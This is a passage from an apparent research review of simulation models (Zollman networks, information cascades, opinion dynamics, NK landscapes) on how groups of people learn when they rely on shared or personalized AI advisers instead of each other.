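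These reasoners are ideal only in the narrow sense that they apply Bayes's rule perfectly to each piece of evidence, but they don't account for why they received it. Someone who took into account that like-minded colleagues mostly pass on evidence for their shared view would be harder to mislead. Limiting what people shared helped in these simulations, but groups did better when they shared freely with people who disagreed.

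*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) examines what people share rather than how much. It contrasts "monists", who fit everything they learn into one picture of the world, with "pluralists", who keep rival theories in mind, along with each theory's predictions and their degree of confidence in it. The example is the eighteenth-century dispute over burning. According to the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so what is left should weigh less. According to the oxygen theory, burning takes up part of the air, so what is left should weigh more.

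In one simulation, the oxygen theory was right and the phlogiston theory was wrong. Eight people measured only the uptake of gas, which both theories predicted equally well, and eight measured only the change in mass. When pluralists told each other what each theory predicted, the gas group still came to favour phlogiston, while the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also told each other how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. Passing on conclusions without evidence misled people in the marble example, but it helped here because the mass group's conclusions rested on evidence the gas group could not collect.

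Whether network models need pluralists depends on the question being studied. Zollman's doctors weigh two possible success rates for B, which is enough to study whether a group abandons a treatment too soon. Monists can't show a community changing its explanation, because the model tracks their estimates but not which theory they accept. But the combustion model leaves out the cause of the Zollman effect, which is that people stop testing a theory. Its members can't stop, because they receive the same observations whatever they believe.

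### When a cut in communication could help

Whether people drop their links for an AI adviser or for any other reason, the group has the best chance of gaining when these conditions hold together:

- People learn about an option mainly by trying it. If the evidence arrives anyway, losing a link usually just means losing information.
- The problem is hard in a way that punishes early agreement. Either each new batch of results is weak evidence that people nevertheless act on, or a decent answer draws them away from a better one that is difficult to reach later.
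- People would otherwise rush to whatever currently looks best. A group with enough stubborn or experimenting members already has variety and can use the extra information.
- They start with different ideas and pursue them while apart. In three of Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so their visits gave them nothing to combine.
- What they find still reaches the others eventually, while there is time to use it. The partly connected groups fell behind at first, and would have stayed stuck if the pairs had never met.
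- The lost links mostly carried answers to copy, or joined people who already agreed. Losing a collaborator with different skills, or the one colleague who would have spotted a flawed method, is a different kind of loss, and nothing in these models suggests that a group gains from it.

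## What changes in a network when people consult AI in private

The models so far remove links without replacing them. But when ten doctors skip the monthly meeting because each now asks an AI adviser, the 45 links between them disappear and ten new ones form, one between each doctor and their adviser. A map of who talks to whom that left out the AI would show ten isolated people. If they all use the same adviser, they form a star with the adviser at the centre, and any two doctors are only two steps apart.

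A shared adviser can remove the protection that sparse links give. If it passes on everyone's results, all ten doctors see the same evidence, as in the complete network, and the group again has only one chance to keep the better treatment. If it learns nothing from its users, the doctors still share a source and also lose access to each other's results.

Some evidence suggests that links between people weaken. In an experiment reported in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), using a language model for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. The experiment measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they do. The paper also cites research by Zhai and Qu, in which workers who asked AI rather than a colleague felt more autonomous and less indebted, and so asked AI more often afterwards.

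Some people in a network still ask each other for help, but the help they get changes. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), students described turning to AI instead of classmates. Those who did ask a classmate were often sent AI output or told to ask the AI themselves, a change that counting conversations between students would not reveal.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, expect an AI at the centre of a network to behave differently from a person in that position. A person can handle only a limited amount of traffic, but may notice when something is odd and can be held accountable. An AI can serve everyone at once, so it should lead to premature consensus sooner on hard problems unless someone deliberately varies what it contributes. They propose testing this conjecture by putting a person and an AI in the same position in otherwise identical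 groups.

### Copying each other and copying the adviser

Private consultation can also remove harmful contact between people. In the marble example, people copied earlier guesses, so their own guesses stopped revealing what they had drawn. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose everyone knows that a bag is either two thirds blue or two thirds red. People take turns drawing three marbles, putting each one back, and then guess the bag's color aloud. The bag is in fact blue. The first person draws mostly red, and so says "red", 26% of the time. The second person then says "red" too unless all three of her marbles are blue. After five people in a row have said "red", even three blue marbles aren't enough to justify saying "blue", so everyone after them says "red" too. In about 6% of lines, the first five people all say "red" and this happens, however long the line is.

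According to Zollman, groups in laboratory versions of this game mostly waste information, as the theory predicts. Individuals are less predictable. Some trust their own marbles over the crowd, which helps everyone after them by revealing something new. Others don't realise that the later announcements in a cascade add no information, which makes the cascade worse.

If people answered in private instead, no cascade could start. About 74% of them would be right, and the majority of a large group would almost certainly be right too. If they all privately consulted an adviser that had drawn three marbles of its own and gave everyone the same answer, a sensible listener would give that answer the same weight as the first person's announcement.

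| | Chance that a given person is right | Chance that the majority of a large group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone relies on their own marbles | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| Everyone also hears the same adviser | 79% | 74% |

Each person has gained from the advice, but the majority is now wrong whenever the adviser is. When the adviser wrongly answers "red", everyone whose own marbles only slightly favor blue follows it, and about 70% of the group says "red".

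The group's answers still contain information about the bag's colour, though. About 30% of people still say "blue", whereas only 4% would if the bag were red. Anyone who knew what the adviser had told people could work out the right colour from that. An outsider who thought the answers were independent would take the 70% who say "red" as strong evidence for red. Much of the damage therefore comes from observers not knowing that the answers depend on the adviser.

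### Results, opinions or verdicts

The marble adviser gave only a colour. Had it reported its three marbles, each listener could have judged how strong its evidence was. Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, tested how much this kind of difference matters. His simulated groups of ten try to decide whether a hypothesis is true, which it is. Each person runs one test a round for 100 rounds, and each test points the right way with a fixed probability between 51% and 90%. He ran every group in four versions:

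- No communication: people rely on their own tests.
- Evidence sharing: people also see their neighbours' test results.
- Belief averaging: each person's belief is halfway between what her own tests support and the average belief of her neighbours.
- Testimony: people tell their neighbours only whether they think the hypothesis is true or false. A listener counts each statement as if it were another test result.

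When people read the evidence correctly, sharing evidence worked best and averaging came second, and both beat no communication. Testimony did worst. It was the only method that led groups to agree on the wrong answer, sometimes even when the tests were good enough for people working alone to get it right.

The cause is double counting. Someone with eight neighbours who all say "false" hears eight pieces of apparent evidence against the hypothesis each round but runs only one test herself. Even if her test favours the hypothesis, the balance moves against it by seven. In the next round her neighbours say "false" again, partly because she has begun to say it too, and she counts their statements again.

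Assaad then gave each person a fixed bias that made every result look slightly more or less favourable than it was. When tests were right only 51% to 60% of the time, sharing evidence did worse than not communicating, because each additional result added more of the reader's bias. Averaging did best, because opposite biases partly cancelled out.

Real listeners may be less gullible than these, since few people would treat a colleague's "I still think so" as new experimental evidence. But Zollman cites experiments in which many people simply followed the majority of their neighbours, and another in which people failed to discount repeated information properly.

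An AI adviser can list the trial results, describe the balance of expert opinion, or just recommend the old treatment. A bare recommendation is the easiest to count more than once. A doctor who hears it from the adviser, and then from two colleagues who asked the same adviser, has heard one opinion three times. If the adviser had cited the trial behind it, the doctor could have noticed that all three recommendations relied on the same trial.

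Reporting an opinion as a precise probability doesn't fully solve the problem. As *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) notes, even perfect reasoners who exchange beliefs can end up less accurate than if they had shared their observations. Suppose two people each toss a coin in secret and want to know whether the coins match. Each puts the chance at one half, whatever her own coin shows. An adviser would learn nothing from collecting and averaging those beliefs, however many times, but would know the answer if each person said which side she saw.

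Sharing raw results is not always best either. In Assaad's simulations, people keep testing regardless of what they believe, so the Zollman effect cannot occur.

### How far one adviser can pull a group

The following example is original to this report. Treatment B is the better treatment, and ten people each start with an estimate of the chance that B is better, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. An adviser puts that chance at 0.4, and each person moves a fraction w of the way towards 0.4. Someone who started at x ends up at (1 − w)x + 0.4w, and tries B only if the result is above 0.5.

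| Weight on the adviser (w) | Starting belief needed to try B | Chance that nobody tries B | Chance that the group eventually loses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 35% | 97% |

Each value in the third column is the value in the second raised to the tenth power, because all ten people must start below the threshold. If w is more than five sixths, nobody tries B, however enthusiastic they were.

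The last column assumes that the ten then share all their results, as in Zollman's complete network, and that the two treatments are very close. The group then keeps B only as long as its most optimistic member does. At w = 0.8, the advice has lowered even that member's belief to 0.52 or less, so a short run of bad results is enough to make her stop. A group can therefore look varied just after taking advice, with some people still trying B, but be almost certain to abandon it.

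If each person instead has a separate adviser, whose view is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that nobody tries B returns to about 0.1% for any value of w. Part of this improvement comes from the advisers being neutral on average, but most of it comes from their independence. If their views ranged only from 0 to 0.8, averaging 0.4, the chance at w = 0.8 would still be only about 0.9%, compared with 35% for the shared adviser. Different AI products may not provide this independence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

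Independent advisers have a downside too. If their views range from 0 to 1 and w is 0.5, a group that shares its results loses B about 25% of the time, more than twice as often as with no adviser. Mixing any second opinion into people's beliefs makes extreme enthusiasm rarer, and in this model enthusiasts keep the group from losing B.

A shared adviser that leaned the other way, at 0.6, would not cause this harm. At w = 0.8, everyone who started above 0.1 would try B, and if B were worse, they would eventually learn that from their own results.

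### An adviser that reaches separate camps

So far, we have assumed that people listen to everyone they are linked to. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too different from their own. Each opinion is a number from 0 to 1, such as an estimate of a risk. At every step, each person replaces her opinion with the average of all opinions within ε of it, including her own. If ε is 0.08, someone at 0.50 listens to people between 0.42 and 0.58. Depending on ε, the population either reaches agreement or splits into camps that ignore each other.

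A later version lets some people also learn from the world. They give a weight α to the true value, which stands for experiments or experience. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added an AI "oracle" that has no access to the truth and simply averages people's opinions. With β as the weight a person gives the oracle, each step becomes:

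new opinion = β × oracle + (1 − β) × [α × truth + (1 − α) × average of similar opinions]

Rodrigo simulated 500 people whose opinions started evenly spread from 0 to 1, with the truth at 0.8. He ran each combination of settings five times.

When nobody had access to the truth, the oracle brought everyone to agree on 0.5, the average of their starting opinions, even if they gave it a weight of only 0.01. If people listened to the oracle only when it was close to their own view, separate camps usually remained. An adviser that mostly echoed its user's opinion would presumably be no better at bringing the camps to agreement.

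When everyone had some access to the truth, they all reached 0.8, but often later than without the oracle, especially if they gave the truth little weight and the oracle a lot. Rodrigo had expected the oracle to speed things up. People first gathered around the oracle's average and then moved slowly towards the truth together. They moved slowly because, in the equation, once people agree with the oracle, each step closes only (1 − β)α of the remaining gap. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.32, that is 0.68% a step rather than the 1% without the oracle, so closing the gap takes about one and a half times as long.

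The oracle was most useful when only a few people had access to the truth. Without it, those who gave the truth a lot of weight moved towards it so quickly that the others stopped listening to them. The oracle let them keep influencing the others by shifting the average opinion it gave everyone. When 5% of people had access to the truth and everyone gave the oracle enough weight, the whole population reached 0.8. Limiting the average to informed people's opinions made little further difference to how close the population came to the truth.

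People in the model still talk to each other, and the oracle never misreports the average. The model therefore describes an adviser that supplements conversation better than one that replaces it. It also leaves out the Zollman effect, because people's access to the truth doesn't depend on what anyone chooses to try.

### When the adviser learns from its users

An adviser that collects its users' opinions can also influence them with their own opinions. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a model where everyone starts with one equally good observation, so the best estimate is the plain average of those observations. People then repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to.

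That process gives a majority group too much influence if people mostly talk within their own group. Suppose the majority is three times the size of the minority, so it should have 75% of the influence. If two people in the same group are ten times more likely to be linked than two people in different groups, the model's equations give the majority about 88%. Minority members hear far more from the majority than majority members hear from the minority.

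An adviser trained on everyone's opinions could correct the imbalance by giving the minority extra weight. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when the adviser updates slowly, some range of weightings improves the final consensus across many levels of segregation and every pattern of reliance on the adviser. When it updates fast, essentially no weighting improves the consensus under all those conditions, because the adviser is mostly learning opinions it has just helped to shape. Working under all those conditions is a demanding standard, and a suitable weighting could still help in a population whose habits were well known.

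Another approach is to train a separate adviser for each topic, only on the group with first-hand knowledge of that topic. These local advisers improved learning on every topic, and replacing them with one global adviser made learning worse on at least one. The result depends on knowing which group is informed about each topic, which is often unclear in practice.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a network with no links between users, which makes it an exact star with the adviser at the centre. Each user repeatedly makes her own noisy observations of some quantity and tells only the adviser what she believes. The adviser combines the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. Users treat that report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs.

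How much this matters depends on three numbers: the count of users, the trust λ₁ that the adviser places in each user, and the trust λ₂ that each user places in the adviser. A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. When confidence travels from the users to the adviser and back, it is multiplied by

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

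If the product is 1 or less, new observations eventually outweigh the recycled opinions and everyone reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows only steadily, so the group becomes certain of a wrong value and later observations can't correct it. With 100 users, this happens when trust on both sides is above 0.1. With ten users, the threshold is about 0.32.

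The theorem doesn't give the size of the group's error. The equations imply that at a product of 1.1, the final estimate rests mainly on the first 40 or so rounds of observations. With 100 users, that estimate could be quite accurate. At a product of 100, it rests on little more than the first round or two. Having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in, because lock-in depends on the total weight the adviser gives them all, and the adviser may give each one less weight as their number grows.

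Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a language model played people who consulted a supposed authority on four contested questions. The authority's views came entirely from the group. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four questions. However, simulated people may defer more readily than real ones, and the simulations could not test accuracy because the questions had no agreed right answer.

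In records of 167,062 people using ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to turn downward when a new model version arrived. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 ones. The researchers don't know what caused the downturns, and the messages don't show whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate.

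### A source that never changes its view

Some advisers may not learn from their users. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, added a source of this kind to Zollman's model. In their version, a drug company tests only its own drug and overstates its effectiveness, whatever anyone else finds. The better drug works 51% of the time and the company's works 50%, but the company's reported results average 53%.

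The doctors can never settle on the better drug permanently. Once they all use it, only the company still produces results on its own drug, and sooner or later a doctor believes those results and switches. Her own honest results then help to correct the mistake, until she and her colleagues return to the better drug and the company is again the only one testing its drug.

More links between doctors helped here, in contrast to Zollman's result. Six doctors used the better drug 42% of the time in the wheel and 63% in the complete network. In a well-connected network, a few doctors' honest results reach everyone, so fewer doctors have to keep using the worse drug to expose the company's claims. If doctors replaced those links with private consultations, they would lose their main defence against a source that misleads them all in the same direction.

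Holman and Bruner's historical example also involved a reference book that doctors could consult alone. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and the largest found that it increased miscarriages. Yet the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, whose entries came from the manufacturers, listed it for this use from 1947 until 1969 without mentioning the contrary evidence. In 1960, over half of busy doctors consulted the book daily. Its effect on prescribing is hard to separate from that of advertisements and sales visits, which carried the same message.

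Doctors in the model did much better when they could adjust how much they trusted each source. Each compared every source's results with what she already believed and gave less weight to sources whose figures seemed too unlikely. When the company overstated its drug's success rate by eight percentage points, doctors who had to trust everyone equally almost never used the better drug, while those who could adjust their trust used it 80% of the time. Large exaggerations were easier to detect than small ones, and a few doctors kept trusting the company because its figures had already shaped what they expected.

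This defence works only if people have figures they can check. A doctor can test a reported success rate against her own patients' results, but she has much less to test if she is given only a recommendation.

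## Simulations of research communities that consult AI

Zollman's doctors choose between two treatments, but most research involves many choices that affect one another. A team developing a drug must choose a dose, a group of patients and a way to analyse the data, and a dose that suits one group may be wrong for another. Two simulation studies, from 2025 and 2026, gave an AI adviser to groups facing such problems. Both compared giving everyone the same advice with fitting the advice to each user's situation.

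### A problem made of linked choices

The two studies use the NK landscape, a model that Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin published in 1987 to study evolution. A strategy consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes a score between 0 and 1, which depends on the choice itself and on K of the others. The value of the strategy is the average of the N scores:

f(d) = (1/N) × [φ₁(d₁; S₁) + φ₂(d₂; S₂) + … + φ_N(d_N; S_N)]

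Here d is the whole strategy, dᵢ is the answer to choice i, and Sᵢ is the set of answers to the K choices that affect it. The table φᵢ gives a score for every combination of those answers. In a simulation, the computer fills the tables with random numbers.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to use a new drug, whether to give a high dose and whether to inject it, so N = 3. Let K = 1, with the drug's score depending on the dose, the dose's score on the injection, and the injection's score on the drug. A choice scores 0.9 if it and the choice it depends on are both "yes", 0.6 if both are "no", and 0.3 if they differ.

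| Number of "yes" answers | The three scores | Value of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 |

A doctor who starts with three "no" answers sees the value fall from 0.6 to 0.4 whichever one she changes. If she keeps only improvements, she stays at 0.6, and changing two answers at once would not help either. Her strategy is a local peak, which means that no single change improves it even though a better strategy exists. A doctor who starts with two "yes" answers has a worse strategy, but one more change takes her to 0.9. Among doctors who start at random and try single changes in random order, a quarter get stuck at 0.6.

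If K is zero, nobody gets stuck, because the best option for each choice doesn't depend on the others. The number of local peaks grows with K. With 20 choices there are about a million strategies. If each choice depends on all 19 others, the values of neighbouring strategies are unrelated, so a strategy is a local peak if its value is the highest of 21 random draws (its own and its 20 neighbours'). That makes about 50,000 local peaks.

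### Frequent copying as the baseline

Suppose three doctors work on the example above. One has no "yes" answers, a strategy worth 0.6, and the other two each have two, worth 0.5. If they compare results at once, the other two copy the first, and all three are stuck at 0.6. If they work alone for a while first, the other two each find the missing change and reach 0.9, and the first doctor can then copy them.

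Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The network structure of exploration and exploitation*, simulated larger groups in which less successful members copy more successful ones. Groups that copied frequently did better at first but worse in the long run. As in the Zollman effect, the group settles too soon, but here it does so because the best strategy found so far can be a dead end. Bad luck is not the cause, since everyone on an NK landscape sees exactly how good each strategy is.

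Both AI studies reproduce this result, so it is a fair baseline for them, but it doesn't always hold. In the map game, people earned more in networks that spread information faster, and so did two kinds of Bayesian computer agents that He and colleagues tested.

### AI as a literature guide or a data analyst

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates communities of 100 researchers on landscapes with N = 20 and K = 5. The 20 choices represent a researcher's methods, tools and assumptions. Each round, a researcher has a 25% chance of looking at her neighbours' strategies and copying the best one if it beats hers. If she doesn't look, she explores by changing one choice at random, and she keeps the change if it helps.

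The AI can advise on only four of the 20 choices. It plays one of two roles from a classification by Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett. As a literature guide, it tells researchers what others have found, so asking it replaces copying a colleague. As a data analyst, it suggests changes to a researcher's methods, so asking it replaces exploring. The query rate is the chance that a researcher asks the AI when she would otherwise have copied or explored, depending on the role. The same query rate therefore means very different amounts of AI use in the two roles.

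| | Copying colleagues | Asking the AI | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25% of rounds | 0% | 75% |
| Literature guide, query rate 0.25 | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| Literature guide, query rate 0.75 | 6% | 19% | 75% |
| Data analyst, query rate 0.25 | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| Data analyst, query rate 0.75 | 25% | 56% | 19% |

In each role, O'Brien and colleagues tried a uniform and a personalized adviser. The uniform data analyst recommends the four choices made by the community's best performer. The uniform literature guide recommends those made by someone picked at random from the top ten. The personalized adviser tries all 16 combinations of the four choices and recommends the one that works best with the user's other 16 choices. In every case, the user adopts the advice only if it improves her strategy.

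At the low query rate, personalized advice helped in both roles, and the community where everyone had it finished with the best strategies. Uniform advice from a literature guide gave the community a fast start, but the researchers soon became alike and settled on an inferior strategy. Uniform advice from a data analyst produced the worst final result of any arrangement at either query rate.

At the high rate, personalized advice also led to a poor final result. The community with a personalized data analyst was ahead at first but finished behind the one with no AI. Whether the AI served as literature guide or data analyst, the best result came from a mixed community in which a random half of the researchers had the personalized adviser and the other half had none.

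O'Brien and colleagues attribute the decline to diminishing gains from queries. Early queries improved strategies a lot, but late ones gained almost nothing. This follows from the simulation's design, because after one query, four of a researcher's choices are already the best possible given her other choices, and asking again is useless until she changes one of those others. With a data analyst at the high rate, she seldom does, since she spends over half her rounds asking and only a fifth exploring. The explanation fits the literature guide less well, since researchers who use it explore as much as ever but copy less. Perhaps good strategies spread too slowly among them, but the study doesn't test this.

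O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the mixed community succeeds because AI users find large improvements early and the others keep exploring after the AI has run out of suggestions. But it may also succeed because it uses less AI. If half its members ask at a rate of 0.75, the average rate is 0.375, which is closer to the low rate, at which personalized advice helped everyone. Separating these explanations would require comparing the mixed community with one in which every member asks at a rate of 0.375.

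The harm from frequent queries also depends on the problem. When O'Brien and colleagues raised K to 10, more frequent queries to the personalized adviser became beneficial. With K that high, changing one choice alters the value of many others. The best setting of the AI's four choices therefore keeps shifting, and a new query is more likely to find an improvement.

### The same advice for everyone

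In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) asked when uniform advice does more good than harm. Their example is teams developing drugs for a neglected disease. AI can help with some of a team's choices, such as how to screen molecules by computer or predict their chemical properties. It helps much less with others, such as how to run animal studies or whether patients will keep taking the drug.

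The simulated communities again have 100 members and 20 choices. Ten of the choices form a computational module, on which the AI can advise, and the other ten are outside its scope. Fazelpour and colleagues varied three things:

- Modularity is the degree to which the two halves of the problem can be solved separately.
- Specialization limits which choices a member can explore without help. Each has a random set of 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 choices, since a team that knows molecular screening may know little about clinical trials.
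- The use rate is the share of rounds not spent copying in which a member asks the AI instead of exploring. It ranges from 0.125 to 0.875.

They define modularity as a fraction:

modularity = dependencies inside a half / all dependencies

In the main results K is 9, so the value of a choice depends on that choice and nine others. At a modularity of 0.6, an average of six of these ten are in the same half as the choice and four are in the other half. At 0.8 the split is eight to two, and at 1 the halves are fully separate.

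Each round, a member has a 10% chance (20% in some runs) of copying her best neighbour. The uniform adviser works like the 2025 data analyst but on a larger scale. It finds the best performer in the whole community and gives the user all ten of that person's computational choices. The user tries them with her ten other choices and adopts them if the total improves. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of otherwise identical communities without AI.

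Variety was measured as the number of choices on which two members differ, averaged over all pairs and summed over the run. The uniform adviser cut variety by 25% on average, but the size of the cut was not a reliable sign of harm. Variety fell most when modularity was high, where the AI also improved the final strategies. When modularity was low, variety fell less, but the final strategies were no better or even worse. At high modularity, members became more alike partly because they adopted better computational choices.

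The adviser reliably improved the final result only when modularity was at least 0.8, and mainly at low to moderate use rates. At 0.7 or below it made little difference at best, and it did harm when members used it often.

In the first ten rounds, the adviser produced large gains whether members could explore 5 choices or 15. By the time the communities had settled, those whose members could explore 5 kept a small gain, but in those whose members could explore 15, the gain had often turned into a loss. These more skilled members could have found more by themselves, so they gave up more by following the adviser.

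Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes of harm. One is premature consensus, which frequent copying also produces. When modularity is high, the advice usually fits, so members adopt it, and the community converges on the computational choices of whoever is leading at the time. If those choices are a local peak, the search ends there. This is why the gains shrank as use rose, even on the most separable problems.

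The other cause is that members use up rounds on advice that doesn't fit the rest of their strategy. In the three-choice example, suppose the AI advises on only the drug and the dose, and the best performer answers "yes" to everything. A doctor with three "no" answers would be told to change the drug and the dose but not the injection. That would lower the value of her strategy from 0.6 to 0.5, so she would reject the advice, but she would still have used up a round. At a use rate of 0.875, members explore in only about 11 of 100 rounds, compared with 90 in a community without AI. A member who can explore ten choices then has time to try each about once. Her colleagues also have fewer new strategies to copy from her.

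### Random advice and personalized advice

These two causes call for different remedies. Fazelpour and colleagues tested a randomized adviser, which gives each user the ten computational choices of someone drawn from the top ten performers. This should slow convergence on one strategy, but it doesn't tailor the advice to the user. They also tested a one-choice personalized adviser, which recommends the single computational change that would help the user most, given her whole strategy. A later version recommends the best two changes.

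| Adviser | Modularity of 0.7 or less | Fully separate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No gain, or harm at high use | Gains that shrink as use rises |
| Randomized | No gain, or harm at high use | Gains that last at high use |
| One-choice personalized | Substantial gains | Gains slightly smaller than the randomized adviser's |
| Two-choice personalized | Larger gains than with one choice | Larger gains than with one choice |

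In one sentence that contradicts the table, Fazelpour and colleagues say that at low modularity the randomized adviser did about as well as the one-choice personalized adviser, and that both ranged from useless to harmful. They seem to have meant the plain uniform adviser, not the personalized one. Elsewhere, they report from the same charts that the personalized adviser brought substantial improvements in those conditions. They also use the similarity as evidence about advice that is not personalized, which makes sense only if neither of the advisers being compared is personalized.

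At low use rates, the one-choice adviser also left the community about as varied as one without AI, and sometimes slightly more varied. Members with different strategies got different advice, and the adviser could suggest changes that members could not have explored themselves.

The personalized adviser recommends a single change that perhaps nobody has tried, while the uniform adviser passes on ten choices that a colleague already uses, so they differ in more than whether the advice fits the user. To isolate the effect of fit, Fazelpour and colleagues built an adviser that also passes on all ten of an existing member's choices, but picks the member whose choices would work best for the particular user. It did substantially better than the uniform adviser, so much of the benefit comes from fit.

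A separate simulation without any AI supports this. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulates 100 firms on NK landscapes with 48 choices. Some firms copied part of the strategy of their most successful contact. Others chose the practice that best suited their own situation from a catalogue of practices shared by several strong performers. On a scale from 0 to 1, copying reduced variety among the firms by 0.140, and choosing from the catalogue reduced it by 0.060. The two methods differ in several ways, so choosing practices for fit may not account for the whole difference.

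Where the practices came from mattered surprisingly little. When firms could weigh ten practices at a time, they gained 0.021 more than from random changes of the same size if the catalogue drew on the top performers, and 0.023 more if it drew on firms picked at random. With only one practice to consider, the gain over random changes from the top performers' catalogue was 0.005. Firms benefited from having several options that would affect them differently.

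### Why random advice wins when the halves are separate

When the two halves are fully separate, a set of computational choices has the same value for every member. Advice can no longer clash with the user's other choices, so knowing them gives the personalized adviser no advantage. But the computational half is still hard because, with K = 9, each of its ten choices depends on all nine others, the maximum ruggedness for ten choices. On average, about 93 of its 1,024 possible combinations are local peaks.

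The one-choice adviser takes each user up to a nearby peak and then can't suggest any further improvement. The randomized adviser replaces all ten choices at once, so it can move a user from a low peak directly to a higher one. A user may also get a different set each time she asks, and she keeps a set only if it beats her own. The uniform adviser offers everyone the same set, which may not be the best available, because the top performer's lead may come from the other half of the problem while someone slightly behind her has better computational choices.

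*Better than Best* (Wu 2023) reports a similar result for groups without AI. Groups whose members each followed a randomly chosen strategy better than their own could outperform groups whose members always followed the best one they knew of.

The two-choice adviser, which looks further ahead, did better, as expected if short-sighted advice is the problem. Only about 18 of the roughly 93 peaks remain peaks when two choices can change at once, so its users have far fewer places to get stuck. Averaged over use rates, its advantage over having no AI could even be larger on fully separate problems than on tightly linked ones.

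Fazelpour and colleagues suggest a second reason for the one-choice adviser's weaker results here. On a tightly linked problem, a better computational choice also changes which other choices are worth making. When the halves are separate, the AI's advice gives no information about the other half, and members who keep exploring the computational half duplicate the AI's work. In a further test, members could explore ten choices, seven of them outside the AI's half. The gains from personalized advice increased at every level of modularity, and most on fully separate problems, so part of the benefit depended on what members did when they weren't consulting the AI.

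### Why the two studies disagree about personalization

In the 2025 study, frequent use of a personalized adviser left a community worse off than having no adviser. In the 2026 study, personalized advice helped at a wide range of use rates. Fazelpour and colleagues also found that performance rose and then fell as use increased, with every type of adviser, so the remaining disagreement is over whether heavy use of personalized advice cancels the whole gain. Several differences between the studies' set-ups might explain why their results differ on this.

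| | O'Brien and colleagues | Fazelpour and colleagues, main results |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the AI can advise on | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| What one personalized query gives | The best of all 16 settings | The best single change |
| Other choices that affect each one (K) | 5 | 9 |
| Choices a member can explore alone | All 20 | 10 |
| Rounds spent copying without AI | 25% | 10% |

The 2025 adviser gives all its help in one query, and further queries are useless until something else changes. The 2026 adviser covers more choices and changes only one of them at a time, so it takes longer to run out of suggestions. Its users also sacrifice less by asking. In the 2026 study, a member on average can't explore five of the ten computational choices by herself, so the AI gives her access to changes she could otherwise get only by copying others. In the 2025 study, the AI saves time but offers no change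 that a member couldn't eventually make alone.

The difference in K is probably important too, since O'Brien and colleagues found that frequent queries became useful when they raised K to 10. Fazelpour and colleagues saw similar patterns when they ran their uniform adviser with K = 5, but they don't report the same check for the personalized one. The number of choices the AI covers may matter less, because O'Brien and colleagues found only marginal differences when they varied it. Nobody has changed these features one at a time from one study's set-up to the other's, so we don't know how much each contributes.

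The results on uniform advice agree well. O'Brien and colleagues drew the links between choices at random, so most of what affects the AI's four choices lies among the other 16. By the measure used in the later study by Fazelpour and colleagues, the modularity of those four choices averages about 0.3. That is far below the lowest level the later study tested, and uniform advice already failed in that study at 0.7.

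### What the simulations take for granted

The personalized adviser has access to the user's full strategy and the true value of every change it considers, so it already has the answers to part of the problem. The uniform adviser can only pass on what members have found. Even the version of the personalized adviser that copies a colleague's choices needs to have the value of combinations nobody has tried. The results show that advice is valuable if it really fits the user, but not that a real adviser could work out what fits.

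Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that much of how a research team works is unwritten, and that recording it in a form an AI system could use would take a great deal of work. They also tested a personalized adviser that sometimes suggested a random change instead of the best one, and it performed only slightly worse. This result is less reassuring because users in the simulation immediately recognise and refuse bad suggestions.

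This ability to recognise bad advice affects every result in both studies. The simulated users know at once, and without error, whether a change improves their strategy, so bad advice can directly harm them only by wasting a round. Real researchers rarely have such certainty. A trial needs about 1,600 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the cure rate from 50% to 55%. People are also likely to ask an AI about the matters they are least able to judge. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore expect ill-fitting advice to do more harm in practice than in their model, since the damage from a poor method may appear only years later.

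Refusing every change that doesn't help immediately can also do harm, because it keeps people on local peaks. If the doctor with three "no" answers had trusted the AI and changed the drug and the dose, her results would have fallen to 0.5. But changing the injection, the only thing left to change, would then have raised them to 0.9. Users who trust the AI could therefore do better or worse than the simulated ones. In Almirall and Tucci's model, at least, making every firm adopt the most widely supported practice lowered performance.

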